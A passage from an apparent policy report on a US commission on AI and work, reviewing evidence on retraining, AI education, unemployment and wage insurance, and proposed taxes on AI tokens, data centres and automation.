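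The most useful figures might be recent hiring of workers under 26 in occupations exposed to AI and an estimate of how many entry-level jobs would disappear if the hiring trend continued. The bill does not ask for either, but the commission could produce both from existing payroll data. They would cover the group for which the evidence of harm is strongest.

The commission would no longer exist in 2032, so it should publish all its assumptions and calculations. The bureau could then repeat the estimates each year and correct the displacement rates as employers' behaviour became clearer.

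## Do AI education, retraining and unemployment insurance help displaced workers?

S. 4046 would require the commission to recommend laws on AI education, employee reskilling and unemployment insurance, among other subjects. Economists have studied unemployment benefits for decades and have tested retraining in large randomised trials, but they know little about whether teaching people to use AI helps them find or keep a job.

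### AI education

AI education can mean a school lesson on the mistakes chatbots make, a college course on AI for accountants, or an afternoon's practice with an employer's software. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a White House task force on AI education and a national competition for students. That August the Labor Department encouraged states to spend federal workforce money on teaching AI skills. Ohio State University wants every undergraduate to be fluent in AI, starting with the class of 2029, and California State University has given its students a version of ChatGPT. The American Federation of Teachers is using money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers.

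Working adults seem to get less AI training. According to the Upjohn Institute, most workers say their employers offer none. The Job's *Economic Stabilizers* reported that Google has endorsed a bill that would encourage such training through tax credits.

There is no good evidence that these courses raise employment. The closest research is on people using AI at work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15 per cent more cases an hour, with the largest gains among the newest and least skilled. But the company gave its agents a tool rather than a course, and a company whose agents work faster may need fewer of them. The Danish study found no significant effect of AI use on pay or hours. If using AI does little for a worker's pay, a course that leads more people to use it probably won't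 raise pay much either, though the Danish data end in 2024.

A course can also help the person who takes it without adding any jobs. If a dental practice with two receptionists needs only one after it automates bookings, it may keep the one who has learned to run the new system. A trial comparing trained receptionists with untrained ones would show a benefit, even though the practice had cut a job. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), the Washington think tank's framework for policy on AI and work, calls AI literacy "at once very important and quite limited" and similarly warns that training does not by itself produce good jobs.

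The commission could not settle the question within 13 months, but it could recommend that colleges with more applicants than federally funded places fill them by lottery, and that the Labor Department later compare the earnings of winners and losers. Lotteries would cost little because the colleges have to turn some people away anyway.

### The national experiment on job training

The strongest evidence on ordinary federal retraining comes from an experiment on the Adult and Dislocated Worker programmes, through which public job centres help people look for work and pay for some of them to train. A 1998 law required an evaluation by 2005, but according to the Heritage Foundation, the government did not award the contract until near the end of George W. Bush's presidency. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reported the 30-month results in 2017.

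Mathematica picked 28 local areas at random, and says the results therefore apply to the programmes nationally. Between November 2011 and April 2013, it randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers at over 200 centres to one of three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings and computers. The second could also get skills assessments, career advice and other help from staff. The third could get all of this and apply for paid training.

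The offer of paid training made no clear difference to earnings. People who could apply for it tended to earn less while they trained. By the end of the study, their earnings had caught up with those of the group that had only staff help, but they had not made up the earlier loss. Only 41 per cent of those who trained for a particular occupation found work in it.

This result is weaker evidence against training than it seems, because many people in the other groups found training elsewhere. Half of those who could apply for the federal money enrolled in some kind of course, but so did 41 per cent of those who had only staff help. If a course raised a trainee's pay by $2,000 a year, this gap of 9 percentage points would make average pay in the two groups differ by only $180, which would be very hard to detect. Mathematica calls its evidence on training inconclusive, though it thinks a benefit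 within the 30 months is unlikely.

Help from staff had better results. According to official earnings records, people who had it earned about $3,300 more over three years than people with only basic services. In surveys, the difference was $7,100 over 30 months. The lower figure is probably more reliable, because the official records cover everyone in the experiment and do not depend on memory. Even on that figure, society gained about $3,000 a person after costs. The help was fairly modest. On average, people who had it received 27 minutes more individual advice than those with basic services, although they also took more assessments and attended more workshops.

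After the experiment's first 15 months, the Heritage Foundation said the results continued "a decades-long trend of ineffective employment and training programs". Later findings partly support that judgement on courses but contradict it on advice from staff, which brought in more extra tax revenue than it cost.

The people in the experiment differed considerably from the workers AI seems most likely to displace. About 77 per cent had no more than a high school education, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years. The experiment also took place when national unemployment was around 8 per cent and federal money for the two programmes had fallen to its lowest level in more than a decade. A paralegal with a degree and 15 years' experience might gain more from a course, but she would also give up more pay while she took it.

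### Trade Adjustment Assistance

From 1962, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance program offered training and income support to workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Equitable Growth (2026), in its research on lessons for AI, describes it as the longest-running policy of its kind. Congress let it lapse in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped accepting new applications.

Studies of the programme disagree sharply. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department by Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates found that, in the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Participants had spent longer out of work, often in training. They may also have had worse prospects to begin with, and this type of comparison cannot fully correct for that.

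Benjamin Hyman avoided that problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Officials had to decide whether trade had caused each group of layoffs, and some were stricter than others, so whether similar workers got help could depend on who handled their case. Using records on more than 300,000 displaced workers, Hyman estimated that those whose cases succeeded earned close to $50,000 more over the following ten years. By the end of that period, they no longer earned more per year.

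Hyman's method is more convincing, and the longer follow-up matters because training lowers people's earnings at first. His estimate applies only to borderline cases, where officials might have disagreed. Still, it is a good reason not to dismiss retraining for workers with a solid employment record, which most people in the programme had.

### Training designed with employers

Sector-based programmes, which train people for particular jobs with local employers who are hiring, get the best results. Sheila Maguire and colleagues published a randomised trial of three such programmes in 2010, and Richard Hendra and colleagues followed in 2016 with results from a randomised trial of WorkAdvance, a project at four providers. Mathematica cites both as evidence that training can work when employers help to design it. Randomised trials have also tested Project QUEST, in San Antonio, and Year Up,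 which serves people aged 18 to 24.

| Trial | People | Places | Earnings compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,286 | Milwaukee, Boston, New York | About $4,500 more over two years |
| WorkAdvance | 2,564 | New York, Tulsa, north-east Ohio | About 14% more in the second year |
| Project QUEST | 410 | San Antonio | About $5,000 more in the ninth year |
| Year Up | 2,544 | Several cities | About $1,900 more a quarter soon after the programme |

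Per Scholas, which trains people in New York for jobs in IT support, took part in the first two trials and raised earnings in both. Its WorkAdvance trainees earned about 26 per cent more than the control group in the second year. St. Nicks Alliance, another New York provider in the same project, produced no clear gain. Project QUEST mostly sends people to community college to train for jobs in health care, pays many of their costs and gives them a counsellor. Its trial was small, but it found gains that lasted nine years, which few training programmes have shown.

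Lawrence Katz and colleagues later found that these programmes succeed mainly by helping trainees move into better-paid industries and occupations, not simply by making them more likely to have a job. The providers also help with childcare and transport, among other things, and know which employers are recruiting. In the national experiment, by contrast, people chose from a list of approved courses, and one in five who started one dropped out.

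Providers also screen their applicants carefully. WorkAdvance took only about one in five, after checks on reading, mathematics and motivation. The control group had passed the same checks, so screening does not explain the gains. But nobody knows how the other applicants would have fared in the program.

That is one reason why sector programmes are hard to expand. Another is that a provider's relationships with employers take years to build. A city also needs a limited number of new IT technicians, so if a programme that trains 200 people a year grew to 5,000, the later graduates would compete with the earlier ones. St. Nicks shows that even a project with a common design can fail with an established provider. Funding is also a constraint. Year Up cost about $28,000 a person, although the companies that took its interns covered more than half. The two federal programmes had about $2 billion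 for 6.6 million people in the year to June 2016, or roughly $300 each.

All four trials also took place before ChatGPT, and Per Scholas and Year Up trained many of their students for office and IT support work that AI can increasingly do. A provider in close touch with employers would probably notice a fall in hiring and change its courses. But the earnings gains in the table came from jobs available at the time, so the commission could not assume that a new IT support course would raise earnings by the same amount.

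### Retraining people in jobs exposed to AI

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Hyman and colleagues, uses records of more than 1.6 million periods of federally supported training between 2012 and 2023 to compare trainees with similar people who received only help with finding a job. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from their courses, though about 25 per cent less than trainees from less exposed occupations.

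Among the trainees from exposed jobs, those who aimed for another exposed occupation gained 29 per cent less than those who chose more general training. If general training raised a bookkeeper's pay by $1,000 a quarter, training for another exposed occupation would raise it by about $710. This counts against the view that displaced office workers should all learn to work with AI.

The researchers did not assign anyone to training at random, and most of their data come from before employers could buy today's AI systems. The gains were concentrated in the most recent years, when employers were short of staff. If AI displaced large numbers of people at once, retraining might help much less, because trainees would be looking for work in a weaker labour market.

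Brookings wants to steer more people towards skilled nursing and the building trades, which are short of workers and less vulnerable to AI. It admits that many young people have learned to look down on the trades. A bookkeeper in her fifties faces more practical obstacles. She may not be able to do heavy work, and a nursing qualification usually takes at least two years, so she would need an income for far longer than unemployment benefits normally last.

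### Who pays for unemployment insurance and who gets it

States run unemployment insurance within a federal framework and pay for ordinary benefits mainly through a tax on employers' payrolls. A separate federal tax, normally $42 a year for each employee, helps pay for administration.

To qualify for unemployment insurance, a person must usually have lost a job through no fault of their own, be looking for another, and have earned enough over about a year. These rules exclude most self-employed people and contractors, because no employer has paid unemployment tax for them. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* puts the number of self-employed people at 16.5 million in 2025. Many part-time workers earn too little to qualify.

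In recent years only about three in ten unemployed people have received regular state benefits. Some of the others have used up their benefits or never qualified, but many do not apply. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost three-quarters of potentially eligible people had not applied, and attributes this to confusing rules and complicated forms. It also reports that claims in 2026 have not risen in step with unemployment. A commission that considered only benefit levels would therefore miss much of the problem.

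Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12, while Massachusetts pays for up to 30. States also differ in how much they pay. Take a bookkeeper in Florida who has earned a steady $1,000 a week. The state starts with her earnings in her best quarter, $13,000, and divides them by 26:

*$13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 a week*

But Florida caps benefits at $275 a week, so she gets $3,300 over 12 weeks. Massachusetts pays about half of a worker's previous wage up to a much higher cap, so she would get $500 a week there and as much as $15,000 in total.

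### Why new graduates get nothing

Suppose the bookkeeper's daughter finishes college in Florida in May and applies for 200 jobs without success. She would get no unemployment benefit, because she has not lost a job and has no earnings in the period the state examines. This would be true even if ten firms that would once have hired her now use AI instead.

Work during college would seldom help a new graduate qualify for unemployment insurance. Many states don't count wages that a student earns from her own university. If she waited tables, she might have earned enough, but she would normally lose her claim if she quit to look for a professional job. About 1.2 million people earned bachelor's degrees in 2024, according to Equitable Growth. The payroll evidence suggests that weaker hiring, not layoffs, accounts for most of the harm to young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

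Equitable Growth suggests a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment to people who are looking for work but do not qualify for unemployment insurance. An allowance of $200 a week for 26 weeks would cost about $1.6 billion if 300,000 graduates received it for the full period. *Solidarity Insurance*, from PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, instead proposes extending unemployment insurance to new entrants to the workforce.

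Such a payment has drawbacks. Many graduates take a few months to find work in any year, so much of the money would go to people whom AI had not affected. Some recipients would have parents who could support them. An allowance would also give graduates time to look for work but not the work experience that the service jobs in Kelly's plan would provide.

### Longer benefits when unemployment rises

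Federal law already provides for an extra 13 to 20 weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment. The program rarely works as intended, and Congress has had to pass temporary extensions nine times. This is partly because the basic federal trigger requires that at least 5 per cent of the workers covered by the system be drawing benefits, and that this share be well above its level in the previous two years. If unemployment reaches 8 per cent but only a quarter of the unemployed receive benefits, the share drawing them is only about 2 per cent, and the extra weeks do not start. States may adopt a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, but many have not.

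The most complete current proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October with Chuck Schumer among the cosponsors. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by 1 January 2028. It would also set national minimums for the share of wages replaced and for the cap on payments, improve access for part-time workers and create a jobseeker allowance. The longer duration alone would raise the Florida bookkeeper's maximum total benefit from $3,300 to $7,150. If Congress passed the same text early in 2027, Florida would have to comply three months before the commission's final report was due.

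Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. That threshold suits a general recession better than a slow loss of office jobs. National unemployment was 4.4 per cent in March 2026. In a labour force of about 170 million, roughly 7 million more people would have to be out of work for the rate to reach 8.5 per cent, so AI could displace a million clerks and leave it well below the threshold. The SCSP task force's idea of setting thresholds in advance could work better here if Congress chose a narrower measure, such as unemployment among young graduates or in clerical occupations.

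Wyden's bill would also pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after technology displaces them. Blake describes up to 26 extra weeks of support but also cites a Roll Call report of income support for up to two years. Twenty-six weeks is enough for many short courses, but a trainee nurse would need two years of support.

Blake thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Senate. A new version would have a better chance of a hearing if Wyden became chairman of the Finance Committee, though it would still need Republican votes.

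### Work incentives and cost

Larger or longer benefits probably do lead people to take longer to find work, which is the usual objection to them. The size of the effect seems to depend on the state of the economy and the benefit rules. Equitable Growth, which favours more generous benefits, cites a study of Californian records from 2000 to 2020 that found little effect. But Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas found that people left unemployment noticeably sooner after Missouri cut benefits by 16 weeks in 2011.

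Returning to work sooner can mean taking a worse job. After North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits in 2013, people ended up in jobs that paid less and suited them less well, according to Equitable Growth. This matters especially for workers displaced by AI, who may have to change occupation. A bookkeeper whose benefits run out after 12 weeks may take the first job she can get and never start the course that would have restored her pay.

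Higher benefits also cost more, and states raise most of the money by taxing employers for each worker. Unless the federal government paid, a national minimum for benefits would make workers slightly more expensive relative to software, which would be a perverse response to AI. Wyden's bill would have the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits, but state payroll taxes would still fund regular benefits.

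During the pandemic in 2020, Congress temporarily extended unemployment insurance to self-employed and gig workers, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose as high as 88 per cent. The share varied widely by state, reaching 90 per cent in California but only 25 per cent in Florida, Equitable Growth reports. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud in pandemic unemployment programmes cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. States had paid new types of claimant through old computer systems, often with few checks.

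### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when a displaced worker takes a new job, even if it pays less than the old one. Wage insurance would make up part of the difference for a time. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a small version for workers aged 50 and over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. It covered half of the lost pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000.

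If the bookkeeper is 55 and goes from $1,000 a week to a job at $700, under those rules she would get half of the $300 difference, or $150 a week, and reach the limit after about 67 weeks. Until then, her income would be $850 a week. Unlike unemployment benefits, the payment starts only when she goes back to work. The two-year period begins when she takes the new job or when her unemployment benefits run out, whichever comes first, so she could lose some of the money if her search is long.

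In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people who were just old enough to qualify for the programme when they lost their jobs with people who were slightly too young. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers calculated that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits. A Canadian trial in the 1990s offered displaced workers three-quarters of their lost pay, but they returned to full-time work only slightly faster.

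The American result is promising, but it comes from workers around age 50 who had lost their jobs because of trade, many of them in factories. Wage insurance for everyone could work differently. Employers might offer lower pay if they knew the government would make up part of the difference, and some people might take a poor job when training would have served them better. Wage insurance would also not help workers who find no new job.

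In *AI Disruption Plan*, a memo for Third Way, Horwitz and Moller (2026) propose a federal wage insurance scheme, together with a national minimum for unemployment benefits and automatic triggers. According to The Job, Anthropic favours wage insurance and training grants if AI causes a moderate rise in unemployment. The commission would have to decide whether to open wage insurance to all ages, how much of the lost wages to cover and for how long. A trial that offered it at random to displaced workers of different ages would answer most of the open questions, but the results would come after the commission closed.

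### Help for AI losses or for every loss

Wyden's transition wages would go only to people displaced by technology, so someone would have to decide who qualified. Trade Adjustment Assistance required similar decisions about job losses caused by trade for decades. Identifying the cause of a job loss will often be harder with AI, because a company can lose a client and install an AI system in the same month.

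The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes all AI-specific schemes. It argues that wage or training subsidies for radiologists, had Congress passed them, would have turned out to be unnecessary. It recommends preparing unemployment insurance for any kind of shock. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also calls for a safety net that helps people who lose a job "for any reason". Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) instead argues for targeted policy, because AI will affect some workers much more than others.

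For income support, the general approach seems better. A bookkeeper has the same rent to pay whether she lost her job to software or to a recession, and having to establish the cause would delay her payments. PERI would let people claim if they resigned because AI had made their working conditions much worse, which would be even harder to establish. Targeting makes more sense for training, because job centre staff can see that bookkeeping is shrinking and steer her towards other work without knowing why she lost her job.

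### What benefits and courses leave out

The June framework from Brookings sorts responses to AI into "brakes", "steers", "buffers" and "shifts". Brakes slow automation, as when Illinois banned the use of AI in place of mental health professionals in 2025. Steers influence workers' and employers' choices, for instance by drawing more people into nursing. Buffers, which include unemployment insurance, retraining and AI education, reduce the harm to people who lose work or income. Shifts would change the place of paid work in people's lives, perhaps through a shorter working week. S. 4046 would not require the commission to recommend any brakes in its final report, though it could.

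Brookings also thinks existing protections for workers are weak. Relative to the size of its economy, the United States spends little on training compared with other rich countries, and most of its education support goes to young people at college. Brookings points to Denmark, where employers can dismiss staff fairly easily but the unemployed get generous benefits and help finding new work.

The United States could take a cheap step in that direction by bringing benefits and job advice back together. Unemployment insurance once had much closer links with the public employment service, and Equitable Growth thinks Congress could restore them. Claimants would then see an adviser in the first weeks, before they had spent their savings or chosen a course for a job that was disappearing. The national experiment suggests that this kind of help pays for itself. Longer benefits, two-year courses and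 an allowance for graduates would cost far more, and Wyden has proposed a tax on data centres alongside his bill (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026).

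## How should taxes change?

Longer benefits and two-year courses would need funding, and AI could reduce the tax revenue that would have to pay for them. The U.S. Senate text would have the commission assess whether AI adoption is likely to raise or lower federal revenue, and then recommend tax policy.

### Why revenue could rise or fall

The federal government gets most of its money from taxes on people's pay, according to the Congressional Budget Office's ten-year projection, *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

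| Source | 2026, $ billion | Share in 2026 | Share in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,751 | 49% | 51% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,826 | 33% | 32% |
| Corporate income taxes | 404 | 7% | 7% |
| Customs duties | 418 | 7% | 5% |
| Other | 197 | 4% | 5% |

Individual income tax falls on dividends, investment gains and the profits of many small businesses as well as wages. Ramzanali cites an estimate that taxes on labour bring in about three-quarters of federal revenue.

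If AI moves income from workers to owners, the government collects less on each dollar of income, because it generally taxes wages more heavily than capital. If AI also makes the economy grow, there is more income to tax. Suppose a country earns $100 and taxes $60 of wages at 25 per cent and $40 of capital income at 15 per cent, which raises $21. If AI increases total income by 10 per cent, revenue drops below $21 only if wages fall by more than a quarter, to less than $45. If AI increases total income by only 1 per cent, a fall in wages of slightly more than 2.5 per cent is enough. Revenue is therefore most at risk if AI displaces many people but adds little to output.

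CBO's growth assumption is close to the 1 per cent case. It expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in most of the private economy over the next decade, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). In an earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, CBO said it was uncertain whether AI would raise or lower revenue.

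Economists at the Yale Budget Lab estimate that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3 per cent, to federal revenue by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be roughly twice as large if workers kept their 2026 share of income. With slow AI growth, revenue would hardly change. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares the $216 billion with the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO projects for 2030, which is about ten times as large.

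Dynan and colleagues look 30 years ahead. In their most extreme scenario, productivity grows a percentage point a year faster than CBO expects, the number of workers falls by 6 per cent, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. They assume the government would collect only 15 per cent of that income. To get this figure, they average a rate of about 10 per cent on new investments that just cover their costs with 28 per cent on existing assets and unusually large profits, then subtract an allowance for evasion. Federal debt would be lower than CBO projects by 49 per cent of GDP. If the same households received part of the gains as pay, which the government taxes more heavily, debt would be lower than projected by 94 per cent of GDP.

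These calculations leave out the tax lost when a displaced worker's pay becomes capital income. Dynan and colleagues think the loss might be small, because displaced workers could be mostly low-paid and owe little income tax. AI is less likely to displace mostly low-paid workers, since web developers' jobs are among the most exposed.

The technology think tank ITIF, which endorsed the commission, doubts that AI will erode the tax base. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that this would happen only if labour's share of income fell dramatically for many years, and that such a fall is unlikely because displaced workers will find other jobs. On the present evidence, the commission could reasonably say that AI will probably raise revenue if it noticeably speeds up growth, though by less than the growth alone would suggest.

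### Replacing one employee

The same effects appear when one company replaces one worker. Only the payroll and corporate tax rates in this example are real. A profitable company pays an employee $80,000 a year and replaces her with an AI service that costs $20,000. Payroll tax on her salary is roughly 15 per cent, or $12,000, and the company pays half of it on top of her salary. If her income tax was $9,000 and she finds no other work, the government loses $21,000 a year in payroll and income tax.

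The company had been spending $86,000 on her, so its profit rises by $66,000. At the corporate rate of 21 per cent, it pays $13,860 more tax, and the government is $7,140 a year worse off.

Small changes to the example produce very different results. If she finds a job at $60,000 and pays $14,000 in payroll and income tax on it, the government gains $6,860 overall. If competition forces the company to pass on its whole saving in lower prices, the company pays no extra tax and the government at first loses the full $21,000. The AI supplier would owe corporate tax only if it made a profit.

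Immediate write-offs change when the company pays tax. A business normally deducts the cost of equipment over several years. The 2025 tax law restored 100 per cent bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct the whole cost at once for property it puts into use after 19 January 2025 (BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*). If the company bought a $100,000 AI machine that lasts five years instead of paying for a service, it could deduct the full $100,000 at once.

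| Change in federal tax | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and income tax | −$21,000 | −$21,000 | −$105,000 |
| Corporate tax, cost spread over five years | +$13,860 | +$13,860 | +$69,300 |
| Corporate tax, immediate write-off | −$2,940 | +$18,060 | +$69,300 |

The company pays the same total corporate tax either way, but the write-off lets it pay $16,800 of that later. At 5 per cent interest, the delay is worth about $1,900 to the company. A company that buys more equipment every year can keep postponing tax, which is one reason large technology companies pay so little. Ramzanali reports effective federal tax rates of 7.9 per cent for Alphabet and 1.4 per cent for Amazon.

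Most employers will probably rent AI, and they can already deduct the fees as an ordinary expense. The write-off therefore mainly helps the companies that own the data centres, which may pass some of the benefit on to customers.

### A tax on AI use

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Casar, Foushee and Jacobs introduced on 6 August, would tax AI companies on what they sell. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, which developers already count to bill large customers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a large AI company would pay 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services, whichever was more. These rates would rise with unemployment once it exceeded 5 per cent. The unemployment measure includes people who have stopped looking for work because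 they think there are no jobs for them.

The money would pay for full-time jobs in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure, with health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave (PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*).

The best argument for the tax is that Congress could pass it without first agreeing on how many jobs AI will eliminate. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the computer scientist Serena Booth says that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong, and will pay for help if they are right. That is roughly true, although AI sales, and therefore revenue from the tax, could also grow quickly while employers kept their staff. Dario Amodei, whose company would have to pay, has called a 3 per cent tax on revenue from model use a "reasonable solution to the problem".

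At first the tax would raise little. By Benjamin Todd's count, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $90 billion in July, and 3 per cent of that is $2.7 billion. That would pay for about 34,000 public jobs if each cost $80,000 a year. Other AI companies would add to the revenue from the tax.

Casar also wants the tax to slow job losses, but Gordon and Patel describe a conflict between discouraging AI and raising money from it. In the example above, a 3 per cent tax would add at most $600 to the price of a service that saves the company $66,000, so the employee would still lose her job. Only a tax above 330 per cent would save it, and the government would then collect nothing because the company would not buy the service. At the proposed rates, the tax could fund jobs but would do little to prevent layoffs.

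The tax would also apply to AI that displaces no workers, such as a tool that helps a hospital read scans. Because the rates depend on general unemployment, they would rise even in a recession that had nothing to do with AI, when many businesses could least afford higher prices. The Treasury could suspend the tax only in an extraordinary national emergency.

### Wyden's data centre proposals

Wyden would raise taxes on the data centres that run AI. In August he released the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which would deny new data centres the immediate write-off, a tax break for investment in poor areas and another for property trusts. The draft bill that followed in October would deny them research credits too, according to the Senate Finance Committee. Operators would also pay a new tax of a few per cent on their gross receipts,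 meaning sales before costs. Wyden wants to make helping people harmed by AI adoption a priority for the revenue.

Much of the design deals with companies that supply themselves. If a company runs its own AI in its own data centre, no sale takes place and there are no receipts to tax. For an operator with more than, say, $25 billion in data centre assets, the government would calculate minimum receipts from its costs plus a normal profit for the industry, and tax those if they exceeded its actual receipts.

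One argument for the plan is that the companies that would pay are few, rich and easy to identify, and they hardly need encouragement to build data centres. The white paper forecasts that the largest will spend roughly $700 billion on them this year. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also predicts that companies will build data centres "without all the subsidies".

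The new tax is harder to defend than ending the tax breaks, because it applies to revenue without deducting costs. If a data centre takes in $100 million and spends $90 million, a 4 per cent tax takes $4 million of its $10 million profit. If it spends $98 million, the tax is twice the profit. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson make this objection in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, published by the Tax Foundation.

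Warner's July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), is narrower. It would end the immediate write-off for data centres that use at least 20 per cent of their capacity for AI, unless they have a high environmental rating. Lautz and colleagues estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after accounting for slower growth. Even in the higher estimate, annual revenue starts at $6.9 billion in 2027 and becomes a small loss from 2034, because companies would pay tax earlier but not pay more overall. Congress could use the money for a temporary programme, but not for a permanent rise in unemployment benefits.

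### Taxes on automation

Other proposals would tax employers that replace their staff. Ramzanali lists a robot tax, a layoff tax and a surcharge for each displaced worker. Bill Gates, who wants to tax robots as well as tokens, says the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

He is right about machines that save very little. Suppose a machine costing $84,000 a year could do the $80,000 employee's work. The company would choose the machine even though it costs more than her salary, because her salary and the company's share of the payroll tax come to $86,000. A tax of slightly more than $2,000 on the machine would keep her in work and avoid a wasteful purchase. Abolishing the payroll tax would also remove the bias toward machines, but Dynan and colleagues warn that large payroll tax cuts would weaken the idea that workers earn their Social Security and Medicare benefits.

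Most of the saving from the $20,000 AI service is unrelated to tax. A tax high enough to stop the company buying the service would keep the employee in her job, but the company would spend $86,000 on work it could get done for $20,000. Letting the company save the money and taxing part of the gain to help her would usually be cheaper.

The right tax also depends on how advanced AI has become. *The Future of Tax Policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) argues that some reforms make sense as AI starts to displace labour, while others would do harm until AI is far more autonomous. Korinek, who has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, distinguishes AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce other things. A tax on a chatbot that someone uses for fun works much like a sales tax, while a tax on AI that designs car parts raises the cost of the parts and therefore of the cars.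 The token tax is too broad by this standard because it covers both.

A layoff tax may also make employers slower to hire, because they would expect to pay if they later dismissed someone. That would hurt the graduates who already struggle to get a first job.

### Taxes on capital and spending

Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more heavily, whether or not it comes from AI. Congress could raise the corporate and capital gains rates, or end the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on an investment's gains from before its owner died. Raising the corporate rate from 21 to 28 per cent would bring in about $135 billion more this year if companies changed nothing in response, around 50 times what the token tax would initially raise from OpenAI and Anthropic.

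Dynan and colleagues say that higher taxes on capital would reduce saving, investment and growth, and that a country acting alone would raise less revenue because investors can go elsewhere. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that if investment falls far enough, workers end up paying the tax through lower wages because they have less equipment to work with. This argument is strongest for taxes on new equipment, which a company can build in another country, and much weaker for taxes on inherited gains or on profits far above what a company needed to justify its investment.

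A broad tax on consumption, such as a value-added tax, avoids part of this problem. Investors pay the tax when they spend their profits, and a business that buys computers normally gets back the tax it paid on them. But poorer households spend nearly all their income, so they would pay a larger share of it in tax than rich households would, unless the government sent them some of the money back.

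### Tax breaks for training

A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give employers a tax credit for 30 per cent of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year (Fox Business' *Bipartisan bill looks to prepare workforce for AI future*). An employer would reach the limit by spending about $8,300 on one employee in a year. Warner's Investing in American Workers Act would instead reward training that leads to a recognised credential.

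Employers have a reason to train people too little, since a trained employee can take the skill to a competitor. A tax credit for training offsets some of that loss. Warner's credential condition also helps the worker, because a new employer can recognise a credential more easily than brief practice with one company's software.

The government may pay for training that employers would have provided anyway. If a bank already spends $3,000 a year teaching each analyst to use AI, the Gottheimer–Lawler credit could give it $900 per analyst even if the bank added no courses. Neither credit would do much for people without an employer.

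### Definitions and borders

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026). He has the same doubt about tokens. The Casar bill partly avoids this problem by taxing the value of tokens rather than their number, and by basing the tax on revenue when that makes it higher. Open-weight models are harder to tax because a company can run one on its own computers without buying tokens. Casar's office says such a company would pay if it used the model to cut workforce costs. Officials would then have to decide why the company had cut those costs, which is as difficult for a tax as for a layoff report.

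Data centres are easier to see but no easier to define. Lautz and colleagues point out that Warner's bill does not explain how to measure the 20 per cent of AI use, and that Wyden's white paper exempts "internet infrastructure" without defining it. Electricity is simpler to measure, since every data centre already has a meter, but a meter cannot distinguish AI from film streaming. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on larger data centres and expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year.

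Companies might also avoid a tax by moving their computers abroad. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, warns that a tax on computing power would drive investment abroad. The risk depends on what triggers the tax. If it applies to computers located in the United States, a company can serve American customers from Canada and pay nothing. If it applies to sales in the United States, moving the computers does not avoid it, although the government would have to collect from foreign sellers. Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centres, but they would tax services to American customers from data centres in space.

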